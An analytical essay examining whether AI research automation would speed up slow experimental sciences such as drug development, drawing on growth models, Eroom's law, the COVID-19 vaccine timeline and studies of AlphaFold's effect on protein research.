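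They expect far more effort than this. The combined output of AI systems on research tasks has been growing about 25-fold a year, tenfold from better models and 2.5-fold from more computing power to run them. In their conservative scenario, which starts once AI matches all human researchers together, growth slows to fivefold a year because companies can no longer train larger models. Effort still rises ten-million-fold in ten years. In the aggressive scenario, it keeps growing 25-fold a year and rises 100-trillion-fold over the same period.

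MacAskill and Moorhouse then allow for physical experiments. Official US figures attribute about 70% of research spending to labour, so they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical work and equipment a weight of 0.3:

S = (thinking)^0.7 × (physical work)^0.3

If physical work does not grow at all, the amount of thinking has to rise about 9,800-fold instead of 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with a further factor of ten, which brings their rounded requirement to 10,000. Even in their conservative scenario, the amount of thinking rises a thousand times more than that.

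### What the allowance assumes

The apparently large margin depends on the formula for combining thinking with physical work. Multiplying the two corresponds to θ = 0 in Jones's model, and enough extra thinking then lets a field reach any speed without new laboratories. With θ = −1, unlimited thinking raises total effort at most 3.3-fold if physical work stays the same, far below the 21.5-fold increase needed at the start.

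In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe another variant, which they credit to Trammell. AI researchers would take on the most easily divided tasks first, so each additional researcher would have less to do. Each tenfold increase in effort would then add about 1.7 times today's pace, instead of multiplying the pace by 5.6. A ten-million-fold increase would make progress about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" in this variant.

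Slow sciences are a reason to take the variant seriously. In the research programme of yes-or-no questions, running 15 studies at once covered four rounds. Covering five rounds would take 31 studies, and covering 20 would take more than a million. Each time the number of studies doubles, the programme speeds up by the same amount, as the variant describes.

The table gives the result of solving the equation under each assumption, in years of normal-pace progress made in one decade. A century of progress in a decade is 100.

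| How thinking and physical work combine | Thinking grows 5-fold a year | Thinking grows 25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only thinking matters | 280 | 660 |
| Physical work stays fixed, θ = 0 | 170 | 430 |
| Each tenfold rise in effort adds the same speed | 38 | 53 |
| Physical work stays fixed, θ = −1 | 18 | 18 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse report more than 300 years for the first entry, but the difference is small and doesn't affect the argument. A century of progress in a decade is easy to achieve in the first two rows but not achievable in the last two, where multiplying the amount of AI by another ten million barely helps. The forecast therefore depends much more on the shape of the returns to research effort than on how fast AI grows, although most of the debate is about AI growth.

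The last row is too pessimistic if laboratories can spend what they save on thinking. If they put the whole budget into physical work, total effort could rise 11-fold, which gives about 35 years of progress. Physical work could also expand as the economy grows. If θ = −1 and thinking is unlimited, laboratories, equipment and experiments would have to nearly double every year to produce a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to build more robots and factories, and in one of their examples the number of automated factories doubles every two and a half years. That would be too slow, but they also calculate that a robot could earn back its price in under six months, which would allow faster growth. Both figures are for robots and factories, and don't cover patients or aged mice.

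### Their replies on physical experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that experiments could slow progress, but give three reasons for still expecting a century of progress in a decade. One is that overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy areas could make up for them. This may support a forecast for technology as a whole, but it abandons the claim that every field speeds up. They accept that progress would be less explosive in drug development and other areas with slow or expensive experiments. An ordinary average also leaves out the way slow fields can hold back others.

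Their second reply is the strongest for slow sciences. If experiments are scarce, AI researchers could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. People who used to do the thinking could move into laboratories, and robots could later join them. Old data and simulations could replace some experiments altogether. How much this helps depends on how wasteful current experiments are. If good planning could eliminate nine out of ten, a field that spends nearly all its time on experiments could move ten times as fast. If biologists already choose their experiments reasonably well, the gain is much smaller, however much planning the AI researchers do.

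They also point out that people did not evolve to do science, whereas developers could train AI systems specifically for research. Such systems could master many fields at once and carry ideas between them. That is a reason to expect more and better thinking, but the calculation already includes a huge amount of thinking. Better thinking helps with experiments only if it makes some of them unnecessary.

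### Feedback between fields

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat technology as a single quantity. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divide research into sectors in their US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They call these sectors an innovation network, because progress in one makes research in others more productive. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips run more AI researchers.

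The network contains two kinds of feedback loop. In the technological loop, discoveries in one sector speed up research in another, which in turn speeds up research in the first. In the economic loop, better technology raises economic output, and part of the extra output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

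An invented example with two sectors shows how this works. Suppose that 1% growth in software sustains another 0.9% growth in software, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. On its own, this loop dies out because each round is smaller than the last. Now suppose that 1% growth in software also sustains 0.2% growth in chips, and that 1% growth in chips sustains 0.1% further growth in chips and 0.5% growth in software. The route through chips then adds 0.2 / (1 − 0.1) × 0.5, or about 0.11%. The total is about 1.01%, so each round is slightly larger than the last and growth accelerates. A weak link to another sector can therefore make growth accelerate if software growth already comes close to sustaining itself.

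Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, a point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. For example, if the first doubling of technology takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. Real growth can't become infinite, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

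Like Jones's budget model, a growth model of this kind leaves out how long experiments take. In the example with the 80% rule, the thirteenth doubling would take less than a month. The acceleration ends there if every doubling needs at least one round of month-long experiments, and it never starts if every doubling needs a 16-month mouse study.

The 5% is the part of the simulation that concerns the other sciences. If thinking can make up for other inputs, as with θ = 0, a field with 5% automation gets only 1.4 times as much research effort from a thousandfold increase in AI labour, and twice as much from a millionfold increase. With θ = −1, the gain is never more than about 11%, however capable the AI is. So 5% automation does little for a slow science directly, and any large gain has to come from a software explosion that later changes the other fields.

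Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. A tenfold speed-up in Jones's model with θ = −1 would require automation to spread from 5% to more than two thirds of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds, in a related model of AI research, that if the share of tasks only people can do shrinks too slowly, growth slows as people become the limiting factor, even though productivity soars on the automated tasks. Neither result shows how fast automation will spread in a wet laboratory, and AI's abilities in software and the size of the economy do not determine it.

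### Whether unlimited researchers can share the work

Trammell objects that growth models of this kind, though they include diminishing returns, still assume that enough researchers can produce any desired speed of progress. His example is doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times.

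He therefore adds a second limit, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes whatever helps researchers divide work, do it in parallel and combine the results, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that researchers can divide among themselves, so at any given moment, adding researchers beyond the second limit achieves nothing.

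What happens after AI automates research depends on how fast this limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual models are right. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology, growth still explodes, only later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks that the limit has rarely mattered in the past, because researchers were scarcer than ways to divide their work, and that hardly anyone has measured it. He still considers a technological explosion probable.

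Trammell's essay is mostly about AI research, where dividing the work may soon become much easier. When AI systems do the research, new ones can start with the same knowledge as the others and share their code and notes immediately. Biologists could use the same systems to divide up their thinking. But dividing an experiment requires physical tools, such as incubators, robots and cell tests that stand in for animals, and developing these tools takes experiments. The limit on dividing work is therefore likely to rise more slowly in biology, although Trammell doesn't estimate it for any field.

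### Gains that need no extra researchers

Trammell acknowledges that AI could speed up research in ways other than adding researchers. Each copy could become more intelligent, and copies could differ more from one another than human colleagues do, although at present they are too similar. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

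For slow sciences, the most important of these gains is a better choice of experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments in AI research. It estimates that the gain from better choices, with the same computing power, doubles with about every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI development, better choices alone make progress keep accelerating in 88% of simulations under this estimate, compared with 51% under one forecaster's earlier assumption of about 8 points per doubling. The estimate covers only AI research, where models can learn from thousands of quick results. A model learning to choose mouse studies would have far fewer outcomes to learn from, and each would take months.

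AI research has another advantage, which supporters of an explosion use to answer the objection about slow experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers two limits, a fixed amount of computing power for experiments and training runs that last months. It argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power and time that experiments and training need. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level, or to run it, has halved about every six months. At that rate, a company that stopped buying chips could run the same experiment with a quarter of the computing power a year later.

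In AI research, a discovery can directly shorten the next experiment. This does not happen automatically in biology, because learning more about ageing does not make a mouse age faster. Biology's nearest equivalent is a discovery that produces a faster test, such as a measurement in young animals that reliably predicts how they will age. Most of the major discoveries Amodei lists are tools, so discoveries in biology can also speed up later experiments, but a new tool shortens only the experiments it can replace.

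## Past cases in which one research step became far cheaper

Over the past half-century, several research steps have become hundreds or thousands of times more efficient, which offers a rough test of how far such gains spread. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) gives examples from drug discovery. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster than in the 1970s, the labour needed to work out a protein's structure with X-rays fell at least a thousandfold in 50 years, and the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold.

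### DNA sequencing

Reading a human genome, the roughly three billion chemical letters of a person's DNA, cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $1,000 by 2022, a hundred-thousandfold drop. If the price had kept pace with Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, it would have been around $100,000 in 2022. The price fell fastest between about 2007 and 2010, when laboratories switched to a new generation of machines.

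When President Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome in June 2000, he predicted that it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most human diseases.

Markov Bio reports in an essay that the amount of DNA sequence added to GenBank, a public archive, has doubled roughly every 18 months since about 2014. Biologists also learned to use sequencing to see which genes are active in individual cells, and the number of cells per study in one large atlas of human tissue has grown tenfold about every three years. But these figures measure throughput, and Markov Bio argues that medicine has not kept up with the acceleration in basic biology.

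New treatments came later and in fewer areas. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, cite an analysis that attributes the rise in US drug approvals since 2010 partly to companies using genetics to match drugs to patients and concentrating on rare diseases with simple genetic causes. Cheap sequencing probably contributed to this, but common diseases such as dementia rarely have simple genetic causes.

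The price of a genome also covers only part of the work. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, which tracks the price, includes labour, chemicals, machines and overheads, but not assembling the sequence, finding its variants or interpreting them. Suppose this analysis had always cost $1,000 per genome. The combined cost would have fallen from about $100 million to $2,000, and another tenfold drop in the price of sequencing would only bring it down to $1,100. Testing whether a variant causes disease may then take months of work with cells or animals.

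### More compounds, fewer drugs per dollar

Combinatorial chemistry produces large numbers of related compounds by joining chemical building blocks in many combinations. High-throughput screening uses robots to test such collections against a protein involved in a disease. It has cut the cost of testing about tenfold since the mid-1990s. Drug companies hoped that testing more compounds would yield more and better drugs.

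From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. Drug candidates also became more likely to fail in clinical trials than they had been in the 1970s.

Drugs per dollar is an imperfect measure of a field's progress because it counts a cure and a slight improvement equally and tracks cost instead of time. Companies spent far more each decade than the last, so the number of new drugs per year was much steadier than the number per dollar.

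The decline also has several possible causes. Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, lists the four that the 2012 paper proposed: new drugs have to beat a growing stock of cheap old ones, regulators have become more cautious, companies got into the habit of solving problems with more money and staff, and researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening improve a drug's chances in patients. Only the last concerns the tools, so stricter standards and wasteful spending could have hidden a real gain from the tools. Scannell tells Lubroth that the number of drugs per dollar has been roughly flat since 2010.

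### Why a better test can beat more tests

Scannell and Bosley explain the decline by treating drug discovery as a series of decisions. A company tests a huge number of candidates on proteins, cells and animals, and only those that pass reach patients. The important quantity is a test's predictive validity, which they measure as the correlation between a candidate's score on the test and its benefit in patients. In their model, raising this correlation by 0.1 often improves the choice of candidates more than testing ten times as many. Most researchers would consider a difference of 0.1 small, and many could not detect it.

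A small example based on their model shows why. Suppose that test scores and benefits in patients both follow a bell curve, and that a compound must be among the best 1% in patients to become a drug. That means its benefit must be at least 2.33 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above average. A laboratory picks a compound with a score that only one in 1,000 reach, which is 3.09 standard deviations above average.

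If the correlation is 0.5, the expected benefit is half as far above the average, at 1.55, because part of the high score is luck. The true benefit has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87 around this value. For the compound to become a drug, its true benefit must exceed the expected benefit by (2.33 − 1.55) / 0.87 = 0.90 standard deviations, which happens 18% of the time. The table gives this probability for other correlations and larger screens.

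| Correlation with benefit in patients | Score reached by one in 1,000 | One in 10,000 | One in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 29% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 45% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 41% | 65% | 82% |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing ten times as many compounds, and raising it to 0.7 helps as much as testing 100 times as many. If a laboratory tests 100 times as many compounds but switches to a test with a correlation of 0.3, its chance falls from 18% to 14%. This is because testing ten times as many compounds raises the winning score only from 3.09 to 3.72, and testing 100 times as many raises it to 4.26, and a weak correlation then removes most of the increase.

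Scannell and Bosley found similar results for most of the other distributions they tried, although throughput matters more when good candidates are extremely rare and the test is already very good. Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In one of their simulations, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for each success, while two successive tests with correlations of 0.7 needed 33 and three with correlations of 0.6 needed 70.

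Scannell and colleagues suspect that the predictive validity of tests used in drug discovery has fallen over the decades because good tests fall out of use once they lead to effective drugs. Models of stomach acid secretion led to safe and effective drugs, which left little reason to look for more. Poor models of cancer remained in use because the disease remained uncured. Some companies also replaced slow, informative tests with fast, uninformative ones. Scannell and colleagues give the example of antibacterial drugs, where screening a few hundred compounds in live animals around 1930 was more productive than screening about ten million compounds against isolated proteins around 2000.

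A better laboratory test can remove a bottleneck in drug development. Researchers could not develop drugs that act directly on the hepatitis C virus until they could make its genetic material copy itself reliably in cultured cells. They then used this system to screen and improve compounds, and the resulting drugs transformed treatment.

We lack direct evidence that predictive validity has declined generally. Companies can rarely measure predictive validity, because compounds that fail the early tests never reach patients. Even telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would take hundreds of compounds with known effects in people. The hypothesis fits the history of several diseases, but stricter regulation and competition from old drugs could also explain much of Eroom's law.

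### Computing in physics and economics

Unlike drug companies, which needed better information, particle physicists had more information than they could read. In the late 1950s and 1960s their detectors included bubble chambers, in which charged particles leave trails of tiny bubbles. *Fortran, physics, and human nature* (Galison, 1992) describes how the chambers produced thousands of photographs at first and eventually millions. People had to search them for interesting collisions. In CERN's *Machine learning for new Detector Technologies*, a physicist recalls spending a considerable part of a master's degree in the late 1970s scanning thousands of such pictures.

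From the 1970s, software took over this work, and the number of collisions that physicists can process per second has grown exponentially, according to HSF Training's *History of HEP and ML*. Discoveries did not speed up nearly as much, because physicists also need accelerators. They predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012, at a collider that started up some 14 years after CERN's governing council approved it. CERN Courier reports that nobody could analyse collider data without the field's heavy investment in computing. Computing made larger experiments possible, but it could not speed up their construction by the same factor. Hall (2025) uses the field as an example of how much work computers leave to people.

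Something similar happened in economics with regressions, the statistical calculations in Jones's example. Xavier Sala-i-Martin's 1997 paper *I Just Ran Two Million Regressions* examined which national characteristics are associated with economic growth. By then the calculations took little effort, but only a limited number of countries had usable data. It is hard to say how much economics gained from computers, because the field has no agreed unit of progress. Jones also points to telescopes, microscopes and spectrometers, which detect far more than the human eye but have not sped up their fields to the same degree.

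### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines differ from the other cases in that a whole project, rather than one step, became about ten times as fast. New vaccines usually take around ten years to develop, and the fastest earlier one, against mumps, took about four. In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take a year to a year and a half. Moderna's vaccine received emergency authorisation in the United States 342 days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus.

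| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine from the published genome | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing the first trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials of safety and dose | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to its first result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
| Further data and the regulator's decision | 16 November to 18 December | 32 |

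Cheap sequencing helped because vaccine design could begin as soon as the genome was public. But the design took only two days, so doing it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the total time. Those two days leave out years of earlier research on messenger RNA and on the proteins of related coronaviruses. The three stages after the first injection took 277 days, or 81% of the total.

Most of the time saved came from doing steps at the same time. Vaccine makers usually wait for the result of one trial phase before they pay for the next, because most candidates fail. Moderna began its second phase in May while still following the volunteers from the first, and began its third in July. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the second and third phases into one trial. The US government ordered 100 million doses from Moderna in August, three months before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and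 factories started production early. British and European regulators examined data as they came in instead of waiting for a complete application.

Some waits remained because they depended on the human body and the course of the epidemic. Moderna's volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and the trial counted infections only from two weeks after the second. Researchers then had to wait for enough volunteers to fall ill. The first result was based on 95 cases, 90 of them among people who had received a placebo. The US regulator also wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half the participants. A trial with 30,000 people was still too small to find the rarest side effects, such as the blood clots that doctors noticed in 2021 after millions of people had received AstraZeneca's vaccine.

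This history gives optimists good evidence that much of the usual ten years can be cut. However, governments removed the delays by accepting a financial risk that companies normally avoid. Some of the bets failed, including both of Merck's vaccine candidates, which it abandoned in January 2021. AI does not supply that money, but it could reduce the risk. If one candidate in ten succeeds, a company that builds a factory early wastes it nine times out of ten. If AI raised the success rate to one in two, overlapping the phases would be much easier to justify for ordinary diseases.

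### What would have happened without the tools

A field may benefit from a powerful tool without speeding up, because keeping up the same rate of progress can take more research over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They also estimated that research productivity in the US economy as a whole, meaning the growth produced by a given amount of research, halves about every 13 years.

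Chip designers' computers and design software kept improving throughout this period. If these tools doubled the designers' productivity, the same progress without them would have taken 36 times as many researchers. If the tools had no effect, it would still have taken 18 times as many. The data on chips and researchers are the same in both cases, so a forecaster cannot use them to work out how much the tools contributed.

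The result also depends on what counts as a unit of progress. Bloom and colleagues treat every doubling of chip density as equal progress. If they had instead counted the transistors added to a chip, output per researcher would have risen many thousandfold.

Eroom's law could hide a gain in the same way. Suppose a new tool made 10% of drug research free. In Jones's budget model with θ = −1, research would become 1.23 times as productive, counting the spending released for other work. With drugs per dollar falling by about 7.4% a year, the decline would cancel that gain in less than three years, and it would hardly show in the trend from 1950 to 2010. To find it, researchers would have to compare companies or fields that got the tool at different times but were otherwise on similar paths.

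### One step or many

Sequencing machines, screening robots and regression software each improved one research step or a few. AI may take over many steps at once, which would give a larger speed-up than multiplying the gains from each step. In the budget model, making a tenth of the spending free gives a speed-up of 1.23, and nine such speed-ups multiply to about 6.7. Making nine tenths free at once gives 100, because each step made free leaves the others with a larger share of the remaining spending. If the steps take up time instead of money, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.11 for eliminating one tenth of the time and 10 for eliminating nine tenths.

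So the record of single tools does not set an upper limit on the speed-up from AI. How much AI differs from them depends on which research steps it takes over. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) expect its benefits to vary by stage, with strong help in design, for example from the protein model AlphaFold, and subtler help in finding questions. They treat AI as a tool that helps people search large sets of possibilities, as combinatorial chemistry and screening did.

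In the interview with Lubroth, Scannell asks why AI should raise the productivity of drug research when sequencing, protein structures and genetically altered animals did not. He considers the new tools very useful but thinks that data, not algorithms, often limit them in biology. Some AI companies choose the biological test that is easiest to automate, but if the test is poor, faster software only produces wrong answers sooner. He is more enthusiastic about companies that first work out which measurements reflect human disease and then use AI to collect and analyse more of them. In the example above, those companies move down the table as well as across it.

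The gains may also come late. Scannell borrows a comparison with American factories, which at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. Productivity rose substantially only after owners had rebuilt the factories around small motors at each workstation, which took another 20 to 30 years. If laboratories need a similar reorganisation, the first decade of AI in biology could look as disappointing as the first decade of cheap sequencing, and a large gain could still follow.

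About 90% of the drug candidates that enter human trials fail, according to Scannell, although they presumably did well in cells and animals. If AI only speeds up the steps before the trials, more candidates will enter them and the failure rate should stay about the same. If AI improves predictive validity, the failure rate for comparable diseases should fall. Forecasters would see that drop in early trials, years before the number of approved drugs rises.

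## Research output in fields that have taken up AI

If slow experiments limit research, AI should speed up a field most when a computer can do every step of the research, from the first idea to the decisive check. Mathematics comes closest. Protein science is in between, because computers can now predict a protein's shape but biologists still need experiments to find out what it does. Most of medicine and materials science depends on physical tests at nearly every stage. Researchers have published data on all three groups, but mostly counts of results, papers and patents, which measure throughput and not how long a project takes.

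### Mathematics and algorithm search

A computer can search for better algorithms largely on its own. DeBardeleben describes two systems in which a language model writes candidate programs, another program scores them, and the next round starts from the best candidates. FunSearch made the largest advance in 20 years on one version of the cap set problem, which asks how many points a set can contain without three of them lying on a line. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

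Both examples were selected after they succeeded. The public table of largest known networks, with its 192 new records in 2026, gives a broader view because it also includes the cells that nobody improved. But gaps in its older records could explain part of the jump, and a record that adds one node counts the same as one that doubles the network's size.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 open problems. If each family settles one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. OpenAI reports that an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot.

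Many of the proofs also have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The others may contain errors, so experts have to read them. At two weeks per manuscript, one expert would need about 30 years to read all 722. Proofs in Lean still need some expert reading, because the computer checks that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Mathematicians also have to understand a result before they can build on it.

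DeBardeleben calls this shift the scarcity inversion. Once reasoning is abundant, the scarce things are well-chosen questions, access to the physical world, validation of claims, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. He imagines a search for a material that survives an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow them down to 40. Researchers choose six to make, but the instrument schedule has room to measure only two, and doubling the number of proposals would not change that.

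More reasoning may also bring diminishing returns before laboratory work begins. DeBardeleben cites an experiment in which a system generated scientific concepts over up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it stopped moving further from its starting point, though it kept finding new concepts and links between them.

The objection that AI could also do the checking is strong in mathematics, because a proof needs no measurement. As AI gets better at writing proofs in Lean, the backlog could shrink again. DeBardeleben's answer, that reasoning can't replace a measurement nobody has made, does apply to the search for a material. The checking bottleneck may therefore be temporary in mathematics but lasting in materials science.

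### Protein structures after AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Cheap DNA sequencing has made it easy to find the order of the amino acids, but determining the shape by experiment takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more. In about 50 years, laboratories solved some 130,000 different structures, covering less than 0.1% of known proteins.

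*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes how suddenly protein structure prediction improved. Every two years, researchers compete to predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Until 2016, the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90, which the assessors regard as roughly as accurate as an experiment. DeepMind published predictions for 365,000 proteins in July 2021 and for more than 200 million by a year later.

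If the lack of structures had been the main bottleneck, research that depends on them should have sped up soon afterwards. Besides Hill and Stein, three groups have looked for such effects: Mohnen and Gans (2026) in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*; Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*; and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*. Much of their evidence comes from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where laboratories deposit the structures they solve.

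| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Number of structures that laboratories solved before and after July 2021 | Almost no change |
| Hill and Stein | Other papers about proteins that had no experimental structure, against papers about proteins that had one | 16–25% increase relative to the second group |
| Hill and Stein | Early drug tests on the same two groups of proteins | No detectable difference |
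| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence, against those it does not | 41% more structures, but no increase in first structures |
| Sun and colleagues | Share of new structures that cover novel proteins, against the earlier downward trend | 4.4 percentage points above the trend by late 2024 |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers who build on AlphaFold, against other structural biologists | 45–49% more structures, 2.5% more papers |

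Laboratories kept solving protein structures at almost the same rate, even though free predictions existed for nearly every protein. One reason is that the predictions can be wrong or lack information that researchers need. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, whereas a drug developer may need to know its shape with a drug attached. Hill and Stein add that structural biologists may want to continue the work they trained for.

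Many structural biologists use AlphaFold in their experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow crystals of a protein, expose them to X-rays and work out the structure from the resulting pattern. The last step is easier if they can start from a similar solved structure. Before AlphaFold, just under half of researchers used this shortcut when no similar structure existed, presumably by starting from the structures of more distantly related proteins. The share rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold because researchers could start from a prediction, though they still have to grow the crystals.

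The gains of 41% and 45–49% are differences between groups, which can grow while the total stays flat. For example, if laboratories solve 500 structures a year of well-predicted proteins and 500 of poorly predicted ones, and then move 85 from the second group to the first, the first group ends up 41% larger than the second, but the total is still 1,000. This shift can't be the whole explanation, because Hill and Stein found that the average prediction confidence of the proteins that laboratories solved hardly changed. The two studies also use different statistical adjustments, and nobody has worked out how much of the difference these explain.

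Another problem with the 45–49% figure is that the most active laboratories may have been the first to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot rule this out. Their employer, the Innovation Growth Lab, carried out the study, which Google DeepMind commissioned and supported. Google DeepMind (2025) then described it as showing an increase of over 40% in "novel" experimental structures, although the 45–49% refers to all the structures that researchers submitted.

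Studies also disagree on whether AlphaFold draws scientists towards unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans find that it did not increase first structures of unsolved proteins, and that new work on such proteins concentrated near those that laboratories had already solved. Sun and colleagues find that the share of novel proteins fell by 1.2 percentage points a year until AlphaFold's release and then stopped falling. Both could be right, since the change Sun and colleagues find is a gain only relative to the earlier decline.

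Sun and colleagues also report that the change appears only among papers that cite AlphaFold, and take this as a sign that AlphaFold caused it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because someone who studies a protein without an experimental structure has a good reason to cite AlphaFold, whatever led them to choose that protein.

### Effects further from the prediction

In biology more generally, AlphaFold's effect was positive but hard to translate into a speed-up. Hill and Stein followed about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024. The roughly 8% that already had an experimental structure served as the comparison group, because a prediction added little for them. The number of papers about the other proteins rose by 16–25% relative to this group, and by 35–40% by 2024. These papers cover, for example, what a protein does in the cell and how it contributes to disease.

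The design measures a change in one group relative to the other. Before AlphaFold, a protein with a solved structure had 9 to 18 times as many papers as one without. If research on the solved proteins continued as before, the 16–25% increase would mean roughly 6–14% more papers in total. If scientists instead switched from solved to unsolved proteins, the total may not have grown, although biologists might still learn more by studying neglected proteins.

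Hill and Stein then looked at tests of whether possible drugs bind to a protein, an early step in drug discovery. They found no increase in these tests for the proteins whose structure AlphaFold had revealed. The estimate is uncertain, and the public data miss most of the tests drug companies run. Hill and Stein suggest that a structure isn't enough to start looking for a drug. Biologists first have to show through experiments in cells and animals that the protein matters in a disease. They also think this work may be under way, since research on how these proteins relate to disease has increased.

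Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers that built on AlphaFold as other papers in structural biology. But researchers and laboratories that used AlphaFold did not receive more clinical citations than others. Patents were 23% to 34% more likely to cite both the papers and the researchers. Other recent advances in structural biology had similar effects on patents, so this gain may come from doing up-to-date research rather than from AI in particular.

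It is too early to look for approved drugs based on AlphaFold's structures. Saquinavir, the first drug of its kind against HIV, was developed unusually fast, and it still took six years after biologists solved the structure of its target protein in 1989. Biologists already knew that the virus needed this protein, and regulators sped up their review because of the AIDS epidemic. Research on most of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicted is at a much earlier stage.

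### What paper counts measure

For most other sciences, the only large-scale evidence is the number of papers. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), researchers in the natural sciences published about 80,000 AI-related papers in 2025, over a quarter more than the year before.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) is the largest study of how AI affects scientists' output. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to judge from titles and abstracts whether papers used AI, and checked its answers against those of human experts. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the period predates chatbots, so the findings are mainly about older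 kinds of machine learning.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish whether AI caused these advantages.

Part of the gap could arise even if AI made no difference, because the more papers a scientist writes, the more likely it is that at least one of them uses AI. If 90% of scientists wrote two papers each, 10% wrote 20, and every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, only 2% of the less productive scientists would count as AI users, compared with 18% of the productive ones. On average, the AI users would have written 3.1 times as many papers as everyone else. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes it less likely that this effect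 explains the whole gap. But such scientists can still differ in money, ambition and later output.

Hao and colleagues also report that AI narrows the range of topics by 4.63%. They placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects are close together, and found that batches of AI papers covered less of that space than batches of other papers. This does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by 4.63%, although Hao and colleagues, and Requarth (2026), in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, describe it that way. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, and the range of all topics shrinks only if scientists abandon other subjects to write them.

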